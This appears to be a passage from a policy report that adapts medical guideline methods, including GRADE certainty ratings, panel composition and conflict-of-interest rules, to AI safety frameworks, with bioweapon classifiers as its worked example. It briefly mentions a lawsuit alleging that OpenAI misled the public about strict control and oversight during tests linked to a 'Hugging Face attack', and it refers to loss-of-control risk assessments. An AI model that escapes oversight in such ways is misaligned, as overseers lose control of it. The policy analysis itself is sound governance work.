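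> **Conditional form.** The panel suggests that developers use classifiers on a model that may give novices meaningful help with biological weapons (conditional recommendation, low certainty evidence). *Justification:* classifiers probably do more good than harm, but their effect on attacks is unknown. A developer that protects the model in another way, such as by admitting only vetted users, may reasonably forgo classifiers but should publish its reasons.

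A strong recommendation is defensible for blocking requests that are clearly about making a weapon, because few legitimate users would lose anything and the panel would have little to regret if the classifiers proved useless. It is much harder to defend for ordinary virology questions, which many researchers ask for good reasons. The dabigatran panel gave different advice for different groups of patients, and this panel could similarly make a strong recommendation to block clear requests for weapons and a conditional one on how strictly to filter the rest.

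Before writing either, the panel would have to decide how large a reduction in novices' success is worth having. Guyatt puts this choice of the smallest important difference near the start of the process. Without this threshold, a developer could install a classifier that stops one novice in a hundred and say it had followed the rule.

The panel should also allow experiments. Yao and colleagues warn that an unjustified strong recommendation can prevent the trials that would produce better evidence. If every company always had to use classifiers, nobody could compare novices with and without them. GRADE allows panels to recommend an option only in research when the evidence is insufficient, further studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and those studies are worth their cost. The panel can combine this with a strong recommendation against the option outside research. Researchers could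 then study the model without classifiers under supervision, while the public version kept them.

### Comparison with a real framework

Anthropic promises in its *Voluntary Commitments* that when models reach certain thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards" for security and deployment. The wording is as firm as the strong form above. But this general promise includes no certainty rating or explanation of why a firm rule is justified, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic has good evidence for the safeguards or is acting out of caution.

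Anthropic's earlier promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards was closer to the strong form, although *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left the company to decide what level of risk was "acceptable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks for a "strong argument", but "strong" there describes a developer's case for its model, whereas in GRADE it describes how confident the panel is in its advice. A framework that borrowed GRADE's terms would need to distinguish these meanings.

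The rewritten rule would give Anthropic's readers the reason for the safeguard, the value judgement behind it and the grounds for an exception. To judge whether the classifiers were good enough, readers would still need test results and the company's argument based on them.

### When breaking the rule can bring a fine

Doctors may depart from a strong recommendation. GRADE's handbook warns that courts should never treat recommendations as dictates, because even those based on excellent evidence do not suit every patient. Health services may use strong recommendations to measure performance, but they expect some exceptions. In California, by contrast, the state can seek penalties from a company that departs from its own safety framework. A company that uses the strong form above in its framework therefore commits to following it always, rather than nearly always, unless it writes the exceptions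 into the framework.

Following a recommendation in nearly all cases also offers less protection in AI than in medicine. A hospital that follows one for 95 percent of its patients may be doing well, but an AI company releases only a few major models a year, and a single exception might lead to a disaster. The company's framework should therefore state in advance who may approve an exception and on what grounds.

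Penalties encourage companies to write promises too vague to break. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and released its Astra models without doing so. Because that promise was specific, outsiders could check it much more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate disclosure".

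The fine is small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the law covers, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and other lawsuits may matter more. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight during its tests. If the state wins, vague reassurance may prove risky too. Companies may also come to want firmer rules for everyone. Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August 2026 to make it tougher.

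Companies can also divide their promises between documents. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, and OpenAI has a separate framework for its legal duties. This division could be useful if the legal document held the rules that a regulator can enforce and the voluntary one held goals that depend on uncertain research. But it could also let a company keep its most demanding promises out of the document that carries penalties. Readers could detect this more easily if both documents marked each rule as strong or conditional and as binding or voluntary.

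A conditional rule can be enforceable too. When advice is conditional, GRADE's handbook suggests that health authorities measure whether people properly considered the options rather than which one they chose. A regulator could apply the same test to the conditional rule on classifiers. A company that released its model without classifiers would break the rule if it published no reasons. If it published poor reasons, it would comply, but critics could challenge those reasons.

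## Who should sit on the panel?

The sample rule on classifiers relied on judgements that evidence cannot settle, such as how many blocked questions to accept in exchange for a smaller chance of an attack. Virologists might answer differently from security officials. Medical researchers have studied how much the choice of panel members matters, and guideline bodies have rules for choosing them. The organisations that write AI rules choose their members in very different ways.

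### Specialists favour their own procedures

Eccles and colleagues describe a review of 22 studies on how panel members' professions affect their ratings. Members who performed a procedure tended to consider it appropriate in more situations than other members did. In all five studies that compared single-discipline panels with mixed panels, the mixed panels made more conservative recommendations.

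These studies cannot show which panels were right. Surgeons may overrate an operation because they perform it, or they may know better than outsiders when it helps. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006) cites a study of textbooks and major journals in which experts' advice on treating heart attacks often conflicted with the combined results of randomised trials. In another study it cites, authors with more expertise had stronger opinions before they reviewed the literature, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods.

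An engineer who built a classifier might likewise overestimate how many models it suits, and someone who tests models for a living might recommend more testing. Nobody appears to have compared differently composed panels on AI safety, so this is an inference from medicine. A more conservative medical panel usually recommends a procedure for fewer patients, but the equivalent in AI is unclear. It could be fewer untested safeguards or fewer releases.

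### How medicine builds a panel

Guideline bodies mix disciplines on a panel because members with different experience can fill gaps in the evidence and argue out conflicts over values, and because clinicians are more likely to accept advice that their own profession helped to write. Too many members make a group hard to coordinate. A review that Fretheim and colleagues rely on concluded that a group's judgements quickly become less reliable below about six members and improve little above twelve.

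Methodologists, who specialise in finding and assessing studies, usually prepare the evidence, and the panel then interprets it. This separation makes it harder for members with strong opinions to pick the studies that support their views. For a guideline on avian influenza, WHO went further and had methodologists without conflicts of interest summarise the evidence, chair the panel and write the first draft. A chair also needs skill in running a group, so that quieter members contribute. Fretheim and colleagues recommend training for all members, since many will not know the methods.

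When Fretheim and colleagues wrote, NICE, the English guideline body, had an unusual rule that specialists could join the group's discussion but could not vote or take part in the final wording. A European panel did something similar in the *UEG and EAES rapid guideline* on an operation for rectal cancer. Its voting members were four general surgeons, a radiation oncologist, a radiologist, a pathologist and a patient advocate. Surgeons with experience of the operation advised them throughout but did not vote.

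Other panels still leave specialists to judge their own work. The *Clinical practice guideline on the use of single-operator cholangioscopy*, about examining the bile ducts with a small camera, had a panel of 14 gastroenterology specialists, twelve of whom had long experience performing such procedures. A specialist chaired the panel, and a methodologist was vice chair.

### Discussion, votes and Delphi rounds

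Many panels talk until most members can accept a recommendation. Discussion lets members correct each other's mistakes, but high-status members can dominate it, and the group may end up with a more extreme position than its members started with. Eccles and colleagues consider mixed panels particularly vulnerable because their members differ in status and specialist knowledge.

The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, reduces this pressure by keeping answers anonymous, so panel members can change their minds without having to back down in front of colleagues. For the *Standards for the Use of Enteral Nutrition in Patients with Diabetes*, ten nutrition specialists scored a series of treatment scenarios from one (very inappropriate) to nine (very appropriate). In a second round, each specialist saw their own earlier scores alongside the others' responses and scored the scenarios again.

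Some panels also meet between rounds, which researchers call a modified Delphi. One such panel rated 53 recommendations on obtaining informed consent for clinical studies. According to the *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, the organisers set a stricter cut-off than usual for calling a recommendation "appropriate". More recommendations came out as "uncertain", so the panel had more to discuss and reworded some. With the usual cut-off, all 53 would have counted as appropriate after the two rounds. A report of "consensus" therefore means little unless readers know how the organisers defined it.

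Anonymous scoring would suit AI panels, where a junior employee may have to disagree with an executive or a famous researcher. But anonymity does not make the answers correct. The experts who forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

Panels can also vote formally, and the threshold can matter as much as the membership. Suppose four members of a twelve-person panel work for AI companies. If a recommendation needs 75 percent support, or nine votes, those four can block it on their own. If it needs a simple majority, they have to persuade two other members to block it.

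If the panel deadlocks on whether developers must add a safeguard, developers can still release the model without it. If it deadlocks on whether a model is safe enough to release, that could keep the model off the market. Before voting, the panel should therefore agree on what happens if it can't reach a decision.

### Who writes the rules and reviews the evidence in AI

| Body | Who selects the members | Who is left out | What happens to disagreement |
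|---|---|---|---|
| Groups behind company frameworks | The company | Most outsiders, though directors and Anthropic's trustees have a say | Published frameworks give only the company's position |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office appoints the chairs; organisations apply to take part | Only independent experts can be chairs; AI companies need existing or planned operations in the EU | The chairs combine comments into a single draft |
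| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Europe's AI standards committee | National standards bodies | People without a place through a national body or a recognised European organisation | National bodies vote and comment, mostly out of public view |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | No formal ban, but no 2026 writer is listed as an employee of a leading AI developer | Under the 2024 rules, advisers can have their dissent noted |
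| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | UN employees, and more than two people of one nationality or affiliation | Members state that they broadly agree |

The first three bodies write rules. The other two review evidence without recommending policies, so they resemble the methodologists who prepare the evidence for a guideline. AI therefore has a version of medicine's separation between reviewers and panels, except that nobody who writes a company framework has to start from either review.

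The EU Code had the widest participation, with around 1,000 stakeholders according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They had no vote on the text. Under the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024), participants could comment in meetings or in writing, and the chairs of four working groups turned the comments into the next draft. The European Commission reports that the chairs also polled participants during meetings and received 354 written submissions on the first draft.

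The chairs met AI companies in separate workshops because the Code would apply to those companies. The AI Office promised to make minutes available to the other participants, and the chairs later planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on others' models. This gave the chairs access to the companies' expertise without giving the companies control of the text. But the finished Code does not show which measures the companies opposed or whether the chairs weakened any in response.

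National standards bodies choose JTC 21's experts and hold a final vote weighted by population. Many of the experts work for companies, which can afford to pay for their time. European groups that represent consumers and workers can take part but cannot vote. The committee has mostly worked on standards for high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. But if a suitable European standard eventually covers frontier developers' duties, developers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

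The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report involved 96 experts, and the 2026 edition involved more than 100. A team of over 30 wrote the latest edition, and Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that reviewed it. The rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave Bengio, as chair, the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Advisers nominated by governments could make their dissent visible by having any remaining disagreements with a near-final draft noted in a footnote or an appendix, but the writers did not have this option.

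The UN chose the 40 members of its AI panel from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, they are 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. The rules do not exclude company employees, and four members work mainly at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so the founding resolution left them open.

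The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, about four months after its members first met. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel was supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus. Forty experts from different fields must have disagreed about something important, but readers cannot tell from the report what those disagreements were.

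Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the choice of members influenced the choice of topics. The report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risks, which are also research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and the panel did not explain how it set priorities. This resembles the medical finding about specialists but is weaker evidence, because there was no second panel for comparison. The emphasis may reflect how serious the members thought the risks were.

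The two reviews also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, while Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. If both reviews reach the same conclusion, a framework writer should not treat them as fully independent opinions.

### Could a conference form the consensus?

Bommasani made his proposal for the NeurIPS conference before the UN panel existed. He thinks the Safety Report summarises evidence well but that no established body helps AI scientists work out what they agree on. NeurIPS attracted more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and has the reputation to speak for the field. He suggests three trials: a year-round working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

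His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a scientific bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly to seek agreement rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the alternatives and express uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

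Bommasani acknowledges that this model's search for consensus can leave out extreme possibilities, because scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes that they can estimate in numbers. This matters for safety frameworks because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only what everyone accepted might have little to tell a company about catastrophes.

Another objection is that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, companies employ many of its attendees, and some of its leaders have industry ties. Bommasani thinks the organisers could manage these ties much as they manage conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with ties to a paper's authors can pass it to someone else, whereas a rule on capability thresholds would affect many of the field's largest employers at once.

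A conference of AI researchers would also lack many of the people a safety panel needs, such as virologists and public health officials. It seems better suited to the technical questions Bommasani gives as examples: which tests measure what they are supposed to, and which quantities make good thresholds for regulation. A more varied panel could then use the answers.

### Who takes the patient's place?

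Patients on a guideline panel know what an illness and its treatment are like and can say which outcomes matter to them. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI-assisted biological attack, but members of the public can still say how they would weigh a small chance of mass deaths against slower research.

Involving lay people well has proved difficult in medicine. Eccles and colleagues describe a programme in the north of England that tried several methods. Individual patients on panels rarely spoke and struggled with the technical language, and the groups did not act on what they said. Patients who attended a series of workshops, where staff had time to explain the methods, made relevant suggestions. A patient advocate who was used to talking with health professionals spoke confidently. NICE recommends at least two lay members on each panel and briefs them beforehand. There is little firm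 evidence about which approach works best. A review of trials on involving consumers in health decisions found only six, none of them about guidelines.

The lay members of an AI panel should include people other than users, even though users are the obvious counterpart to patients. A patient usually receives both the benefits and the harms of a treatment. Users of a frontier model get much of the benefit, but an attack aided by the model could kill strangers. Antibiotics are a closer parallel than most treatments, because prescribing them for one person can make infections harder to treat in others.

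There are several ways to represent the wider public, each with drawbacks. Governments can nominate members, but the nominees are usually experts, and UN panel members serve in a personal capacity. Campaign groups can send confident speakers, though Eccles and colleagues warn that people with a cause may find it hard to assess the evidence dispassionately. Organisers could also choose citizens at random and give them time to learn the subject, as Ireland has done with citizens' assemblies on constitutional questions. The group would be too large to draft a framework, but before the panel met it could answer specific questions about values, such as how many legitimate biology questions a classifier should be allowed to block if it halves the risk of an attack.

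The best arrangement would probably combine a citizens' group with two trained lay members on the panel, who could check that the other members considered the group's answers. The panel would still need people who know the practical consequences, such as a biologist whose questions the classifiers might block and an official who would have to respond to an attack. None of these people can settle how likely an attack is, because that is a question about evidence.

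### Getting knowledge out of the companies

Much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them. A panel without their staff might recommend safeguards that do not work or cost far more than it expected, but if those staff could vote, they would be judging their own procedures. NICE's rule for specialists is a good compromise, because it would let company engineers explain and criticise without voting or writing the final text.

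But that rule would be less effective in AI than in medicine. A heart surgeon who advises a guideline panel mostly discusses published studies, which the other members can read. An engineer may be describing tests that nobody outside the company has seen, and can influence the panel by choosing what to mention. The panel's methodologists would therefore need direct access to the test records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company may allow such access but still prevent the evaluators from publishing the most informative evidence.

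Panels can also recruit government testers, outside evaluators and former employees. Staff from a rival developer could spot implausible claims, though they might favour rules that hurt their competitor. Any of these people may have interests to declare. Former employees, for example, may still own shares.

The panel below is an illustration for the question about safeguards against biological weapons, and does not come from a published proposal.

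| Role | Number | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chair with training in running panels and no ties to developers | 1 | Yes |
| Methodologists, one from medicine and one from AI evaluation | 2 | Yes |
| Virologists or biosecurity researchers | 2 | Yes |
| Biologist whose work the classifiers might block | 1 | Yes |
| Independent researchers on AI safeguards | 2 | Yes |
| Public health official | 1 | Yes |
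| Trained lay members | 2 | Yes |
| Engineers from different AI developers | 3 | No |

A separate team would review the evidence. With eleven voters and a 75 percent threshold, a recommendation would need nine votes, so no single group in the table could block it. An outside body should appoint the panel's members, preferably to advise several developers at once, because a company could still pick people who agreed with it. Each company's executives could keep the final decision on their own framework, but they would have to publish their reasons whenever they departed from the panel's advice.

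## Can conflicts of interest be managed?

The sample panel's chair has no ties to AI developers, and the developers' engineers cannot vote. Both choices follow medicine's rules on conflicts of interest. Lima and colleagues use a definition in which a conflict exists when an interest creates a significant risk of improperly influencing someone's judgement in a given duty. A person can therefore have a conflict without being biased.

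### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Financial interests, such as fees and shares, are the easiest to recognise. Intellectual interests come from a person's own work. A researcher who ran a trial, for example, may find it hard to accept that it was flawed. Institutions have interests too. A hospital may earn more if a guideline recommends an operation it performs, even if its surgeon on the panel draws a fixed salary.

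A panel member with an interest can disclose it to readers and the rest of the panel, recuse themselves from a particular decision, or divest. Divesting removes the interest itself, usually through selling shares or giving up a paid role, so it works for financial interests but not for beliefs.

Under the Institute of Medicine's standards, panel candidates disclose their current and planned activities, and each member explains to the group how a conflict could affect the recommendations. Members sell any investments they or their families hold in companies the guideline could affect, and leave those companies' advisory boards. The Institute accepts that some panels cannot work without conflicted members, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the treatment under discussion.

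In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, published its own nine principles. Schünemann, Al-Ansary and colleagues, who wrote them, also accept that some panels cannot avoid conflicts entirely. But their principles are stricter about decisions, and bar members with a direct financial conflict from helping to decide a recommendation's direction or strength.

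The table compares these rules with the code NICE used in 2012, as summarised in *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (Graham, Alderson and Stokes, 2015).

| | Institute of Medicine | Guidelines International Network | NICE in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In writing, before selection | On a standard form, open to the public, with updates at each meeting | On appointment, every year and at each meeting |
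| Chair | No conflicts | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts; if that is impossible, an unconflicted co-chair leads | Gives up personal financial interests |
| Members | Conflicted members stay in the minority | Developers make every effort to avoid conflicted members | May join with conflicts |
| Decisions | No specific rule on voting | Members with direct financial conflicts may discuss but not decide | Members leave if they or their family have a current paid tie to the maker of the product |
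| Intellectual interests | Disclosed | Disclosed, and kept out of the panel where relevant and possible | Disclosed; the chair decides what to do |

### Do conflicts change the advice?

Most guideline authors think their industry ties do not influence their own conclusions. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which 7 percent of authors thought their relationships with industry had influenced their conclusions, while 19 percent thought such relationships had influenced their colleagues. Some of these authors were presumably wrong about themselves or their colleagues, so researchers have to compare the recommendations rather than rely on these judgments.

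The main attempt to measure the effect of conflicts of interest is Cochrane's 2020 systematic review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*. It covers 21 studies of whether documents by people with conflicts favour drugs and devices more often than documents by people without them. A relative risk above 1 means that they do.

| Type of document | Documents in the analysis | Relative risk (95 percent confidence interval) |
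|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Reports of committees that advise drug regulators and similar bodies | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |

The best estimate is that guidelines with financial conflicts were 26 percent more likely to favour a product. But the confidence interval runs from 7 percent less likely to 69 percent more likely, so the guideline studies alone cannot rule out that conflicts have no effect. Combining all four types of document gives a more precise estimate, and the separate estimates are all in the same direction. However, the reviewers had not planned the combined analysis, and it applies to guidelines only if conflicts affect editorials and guideline panels in similar ways.

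A larger sample would not remove all the doubt, because the documents often differed in more than their authors' conflicts. If a drug works very well, its maker can afford to hire many specialists as consultants, and panels recommend the drug because it works. Guidelines by conflicted authors would then look more favourable even if nobody was biased. Hidden conflicts could instead make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was, if some supposedly independent guidelines had conflicted authors. Lima and colleagues cite a review in which 32 percent of guideline authors had financial conflicts they had not disclosed.

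Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues published the journal version of the same review in 2020 as *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. They judged that only six of the 21 studies had dealt adequately with differences between the documents. Across 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, members with financial conflicts were 14 percent more likely to vote for a product (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 21 percent). This is the most precise result in the review, and voting on a committee is closer to what a panel does than writing an editorial is, but the result comes from only three studies.

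This evidence doesn't show how often conflicted authors were wrong, since a favourable recommendation may be correct. A panel rating it for guidelines would probably have low or very low certainty in the size of the effect. The panel could still justify firm rules on chairs and voting, because such rules have few downsides if conflicts turn out to be harmless.

### Rules on paper and in meetings

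*Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton) found that few organisations met the Institute of Medicine's standards when they were issued in 2011. Many that had rules did not seem to follow them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) examined 95 organisations with guidelines posted on an American database in 2012. Sixty took money from drug or device companies, but only four of their 290 guidelines disclosed such funding of the organisation itself.

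Sixty organisations described their conflict procedures in a survey, and 41 of them required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of the 41 had published at least one guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to industry. The true number of breaches may be lower, because some members may have had ties to companies whose products the guideline did not cover. The survey also took place more than a year after some of the guidelines appeared, so a few organisations may have adopted the rule in between. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with breaches.

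Campsall and colleagues also found some evidence that rules can help. They asked organisations about 18 procedures for managing conflicts of interest, such as having an unconflicted chair. For each extra procedure an organisation reported, its guidelines had 9 percent fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32 percent more against them. Favourable recommendations on medical products in general did not differ. Companies gain most from patented products, so this pattern would be expected if the rules worked. It could also arise if sceptical organisations both adopted more rules and recommended fewer new drugs.

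Graham and colleagues report interviews with 14 people who ran NICE's guideline groups. Two of the three researchers worked for NICE, so they had an outsider conduct the interviews. The interviewees thought NICE's conflict-of-interest policy made the guidance more independent, but they had to take members' declarations on trust. Many doctors who almost certainly had something to declare wrote "none" on their forms. Most omissions seemed to come from ignorance. For example, one applicant with funding from many companies saw no conflict, apparently because no single company stood out.

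Recusal also caused difficulties. One chair wanted two experts' advice on a question, but both had to leave the room. Decisions in a guideline are often linked, so someone with an interest in one treatment may also affect the advice on others. Good chairs reduced the disruption by explaining the rules early and scheduling topics so that members with conflicts could miss a session.

Self-reporting can fail badly without checks. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that guideline authors from Danish specialty societies often had conflicts but very rarely disclosed them, and suggests public lists with legal force. The United States has created a public database of doctors' payments and gifts from industry worth more than $10. In France, people who hide a relevant interest while working on health guidelines can face up to five years in prison. There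 appears to be no similar register for AI researchers. A register of fees, grants and free computing from AI developers would let outsiders check a panel's declarations.

### A drug maker writing its own guideline

An AI company that writes its own safety framework is in some ways like a drug maker writing the guideline for its own drug. The company makes money if the rules let it release the product, and it holds much of the evidence that critics would need. The Institute of Medicine would give a drug maker that funded a guideline no role in developing it. A medical panel of a company's own executives and directors, like the group that approves Anthropic's policy, would have a conflicted chair and no unconflicted majority.

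A clinical guideline, though, guides independent doctors on whether to use a product, while a safety framework mainly sets rules for a company's own staff. Drug makers also write internal safety procedures, and few people object, because regulators inspect their factories and decide whether the drugs may go on sale. The main problem with AI frameworks is therefore that nobody outside the company has to approve them. An outside panel could fix this by approving frameworks that companies still draft themselves.

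A drug maker wants panels to recommend its drug, but an AI developer may want both lenient thresholds for its own models and expensive requirements for smaller rivals. When Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry, a panel should check both whether they are too weak and whether they favor Anthropic.

Developers have a financial reason to prevent disasters, since one could ruin the company responsible. But the public could lose far more than the company owns, and the company's own losses stop at that amount.

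The medical studies don't show how large the bias might be in AI safety frameworks. Nejstgaard and colleagues excluded conflicts held only by an institution, and many of the ties in the literature are grants or consulting fees. An employee who depends on one company for a salary and shares has a much stronger tie, so the bias could be larger than any these studies measured.

### Money, access and beliefs in AI

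The table adapts medicine's rules to a panel on AI safety frameworks. It is illustrative and does not come from a published proposal.

| Interest | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | An engineer at an AI developer | Advises but does not vote |
| Shares | A former employee who still owns stock | Sells it before joining, or does not vote |
| Research funding | A professor whose laboratory has a developer's grant | Does not vote until some time after the grant ends |
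| Access to models | An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test new models | Votes only if the developer guarantees access whatever the findings |
| Intellectual commitment | The inventor of a safeguard | Advises on that safeguard but does not vote on it |
| Political or ethical commitment | A professor who signed a letter for or against a pause | Declares it and votes; the panel includes people who disagree |
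| Paid advocacy | A campaigner whose employer exists to promote a pause, or to oppose one | Advises but does not vote on that question |

NICE's code would be more lenient with some of these people. Under it, people with ties to the industry but not to the maker of the product under discussion could normally stay and take part. That makes sense when a panel compares one company's drug with another's. But a rule on capability thresholds would affect every leading AI developer at once, so shares in any of them should be treated like shares in the product's maker.

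Divestment is also harder in AI. A doctor can sell shares in a listed drug company within minutes, but staff of a private AI company may be able to sell their stock only when the company permits it. Until they can sell, recusal is the only remedy. Someone who owns a little of every large company through a pension fund has a much weaker interest and does not need to sell.

Access to models can influence researchers who receive no money. If a safety researcher's next paper depends on testing an unreleased model, a harsh report on the current one could jeopardize their access. In medicine, one NICE chair explained, a doctor who leads a company's trial may similarly get statistical help for all of their research. Standard disclosure forms can miss benefits like these unless they include direct questions about them.

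People who warn about AI have interests as well. A researcher who has argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe might lose standing if a panel found the danger to be small. A safety organisation may rely on donors who would stop giving if they no longer feared such a catastrophe. A donor could also own shares in an AI company and fund the groups that judge it. The same applies on the other side, for example to an economist known for predicting that AI will make everyone richer, or a think tank funded by technology investors.

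The evidence on beliefs is even weaker than the evidence on money. Norris and colleagues found no studies of intellectual conflicts in guidelines. Nine years later, Cochrane's reviewers found one study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) included no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so even a clear result would not have separated the effect of belief from that of income.

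A panel should treat having a view differently from having a stake in the outcome. Experts are useful partly because they have studied a subject and reached conclusions about it, so excluding everyone with a published opinion would rule out most of the people who have studied the question. Someone has a stake if the panel's decision could cause them to lose a salary or a grant. This applies to a paid campaigner for a pause, even if the employer is a charity. Medicine has the same difficulty with patient advocates whose groups receive money to promote a cause. The panel should also ask advocacy groups to name their main donors and any investments those donors have in AI.

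### Conflict rules for AI reviewers

Anthropic has independence rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. It bars the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in the chain of command from having a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers must have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. Anthropic chooses them after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

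The policy also covers incentives that a list of shareholdings would miss. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid. For example, they should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a low bar, because a firm that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers and the rest from banks would meet it. The policy does not specify whether research grants, free access to models or a recent job at Anthropic count as conflicts. It also sets no similar rules for the staff who write the Risk Reports or the executives who approve them, although staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

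Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had to manage their own conflicts of interest in writing *AI Security Priorities*. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped to identify and rank priorities for protecting AI systems. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The ranked priorities include specifications for top-tier security testing, protocols for auditing AI companies and a framework for managing risks from agents. The authors disclose that all of these could expand the market for their companies' services.

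RAND, which employs several of the other authors, put the paper through its own review, using reviewers with no financial interest in organisations the recommendations could affect. RAND gave them the full disclosure statement before they started, and asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review is more useful than ordinary disclosure, which leaves readers to guess how an interest might have affected the paper.

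The paper would meet the Institute of Medicine's requirement that only a minority of members have conflicts, since four of its twelve authors do. It would probably fail the rule against conflicted chairs, because the lead author is an Irregular employee and one of the two senior authors is a founder of the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Reviewers can spot a leading question in an interview script, but they can't easily tell which topics an unconflicted team would have added. The disclosure statement describes the reviewers' task but not their conclusions, so readers don't know whether they found any bias.

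The strictest rules are still a proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to set up a confidential panel of five to seven people to check sensitive evidence behind safety claims. Academics could join only if they had received no funding from a frontier AI company in the past 24 months. Staff of government AI safety institutes could also join, as could researchers from outside evaluators, provided no single frontier developer supplied most of the evaluator's funding. Industry researchers could advise without a vote when nobody else had the expertise, and the panel would record their input.

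A member would have to step aside from a case for any of these reasons:

- They had written a paper with the submitting researchers in the past five years.
- They had received funding from the submitting organisation in the past 24 months.
- They owned more of its shares than they would through an ordinary index fund.
- An immediate family member worked there.

These limits are clear enough for an outsider to check, but they have gaps. An evaluator that got 45 percent of its income from each of two developers would qualify, even though 90 percent of its income came from the industry. The panel would also work from files without the authors' names, to protect anonymous review, so its members would not know when to recuse themselves. The host institution, which would know the names, would have to check them against the members' declarations.

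### Would enough experts be left?

The usual objection to strict rules is that the best-informed people are also the most conflicted. A senior staff member at one of the independent centres that develop guidelines for NICE said that "the people who know the most about it have the most conflicts". Recruitment was hardest in fields with many new drugs, where most specialists had worked with the manufacturers. AI looks similar, since the developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review.

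Some rules would exclude too many people. The *Science* paper on evidence and AI policy has twenty authors, one of whom works part-time for Meta. Under the proposed NeurIPS rule, for five years the other nineteen would have to step aside whenever that researcher submitted a safety claim, even if they had never worked together on anything else. Large joint papers are common in AI policy, so a better rule would count only close collaboration, such as a paper with a handful of authors or a shared grant.

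Long waiting periods also have a drawback. If a researcher had to wait two years after leaving a developer before voting, much of what they knew about frontier models would be out of date. At the recent rate METR measured, the time horizons of AI models would have grown about 100-fold in that time. Former employees could advise the panel during the waiting period, when their knowledge is most useful.

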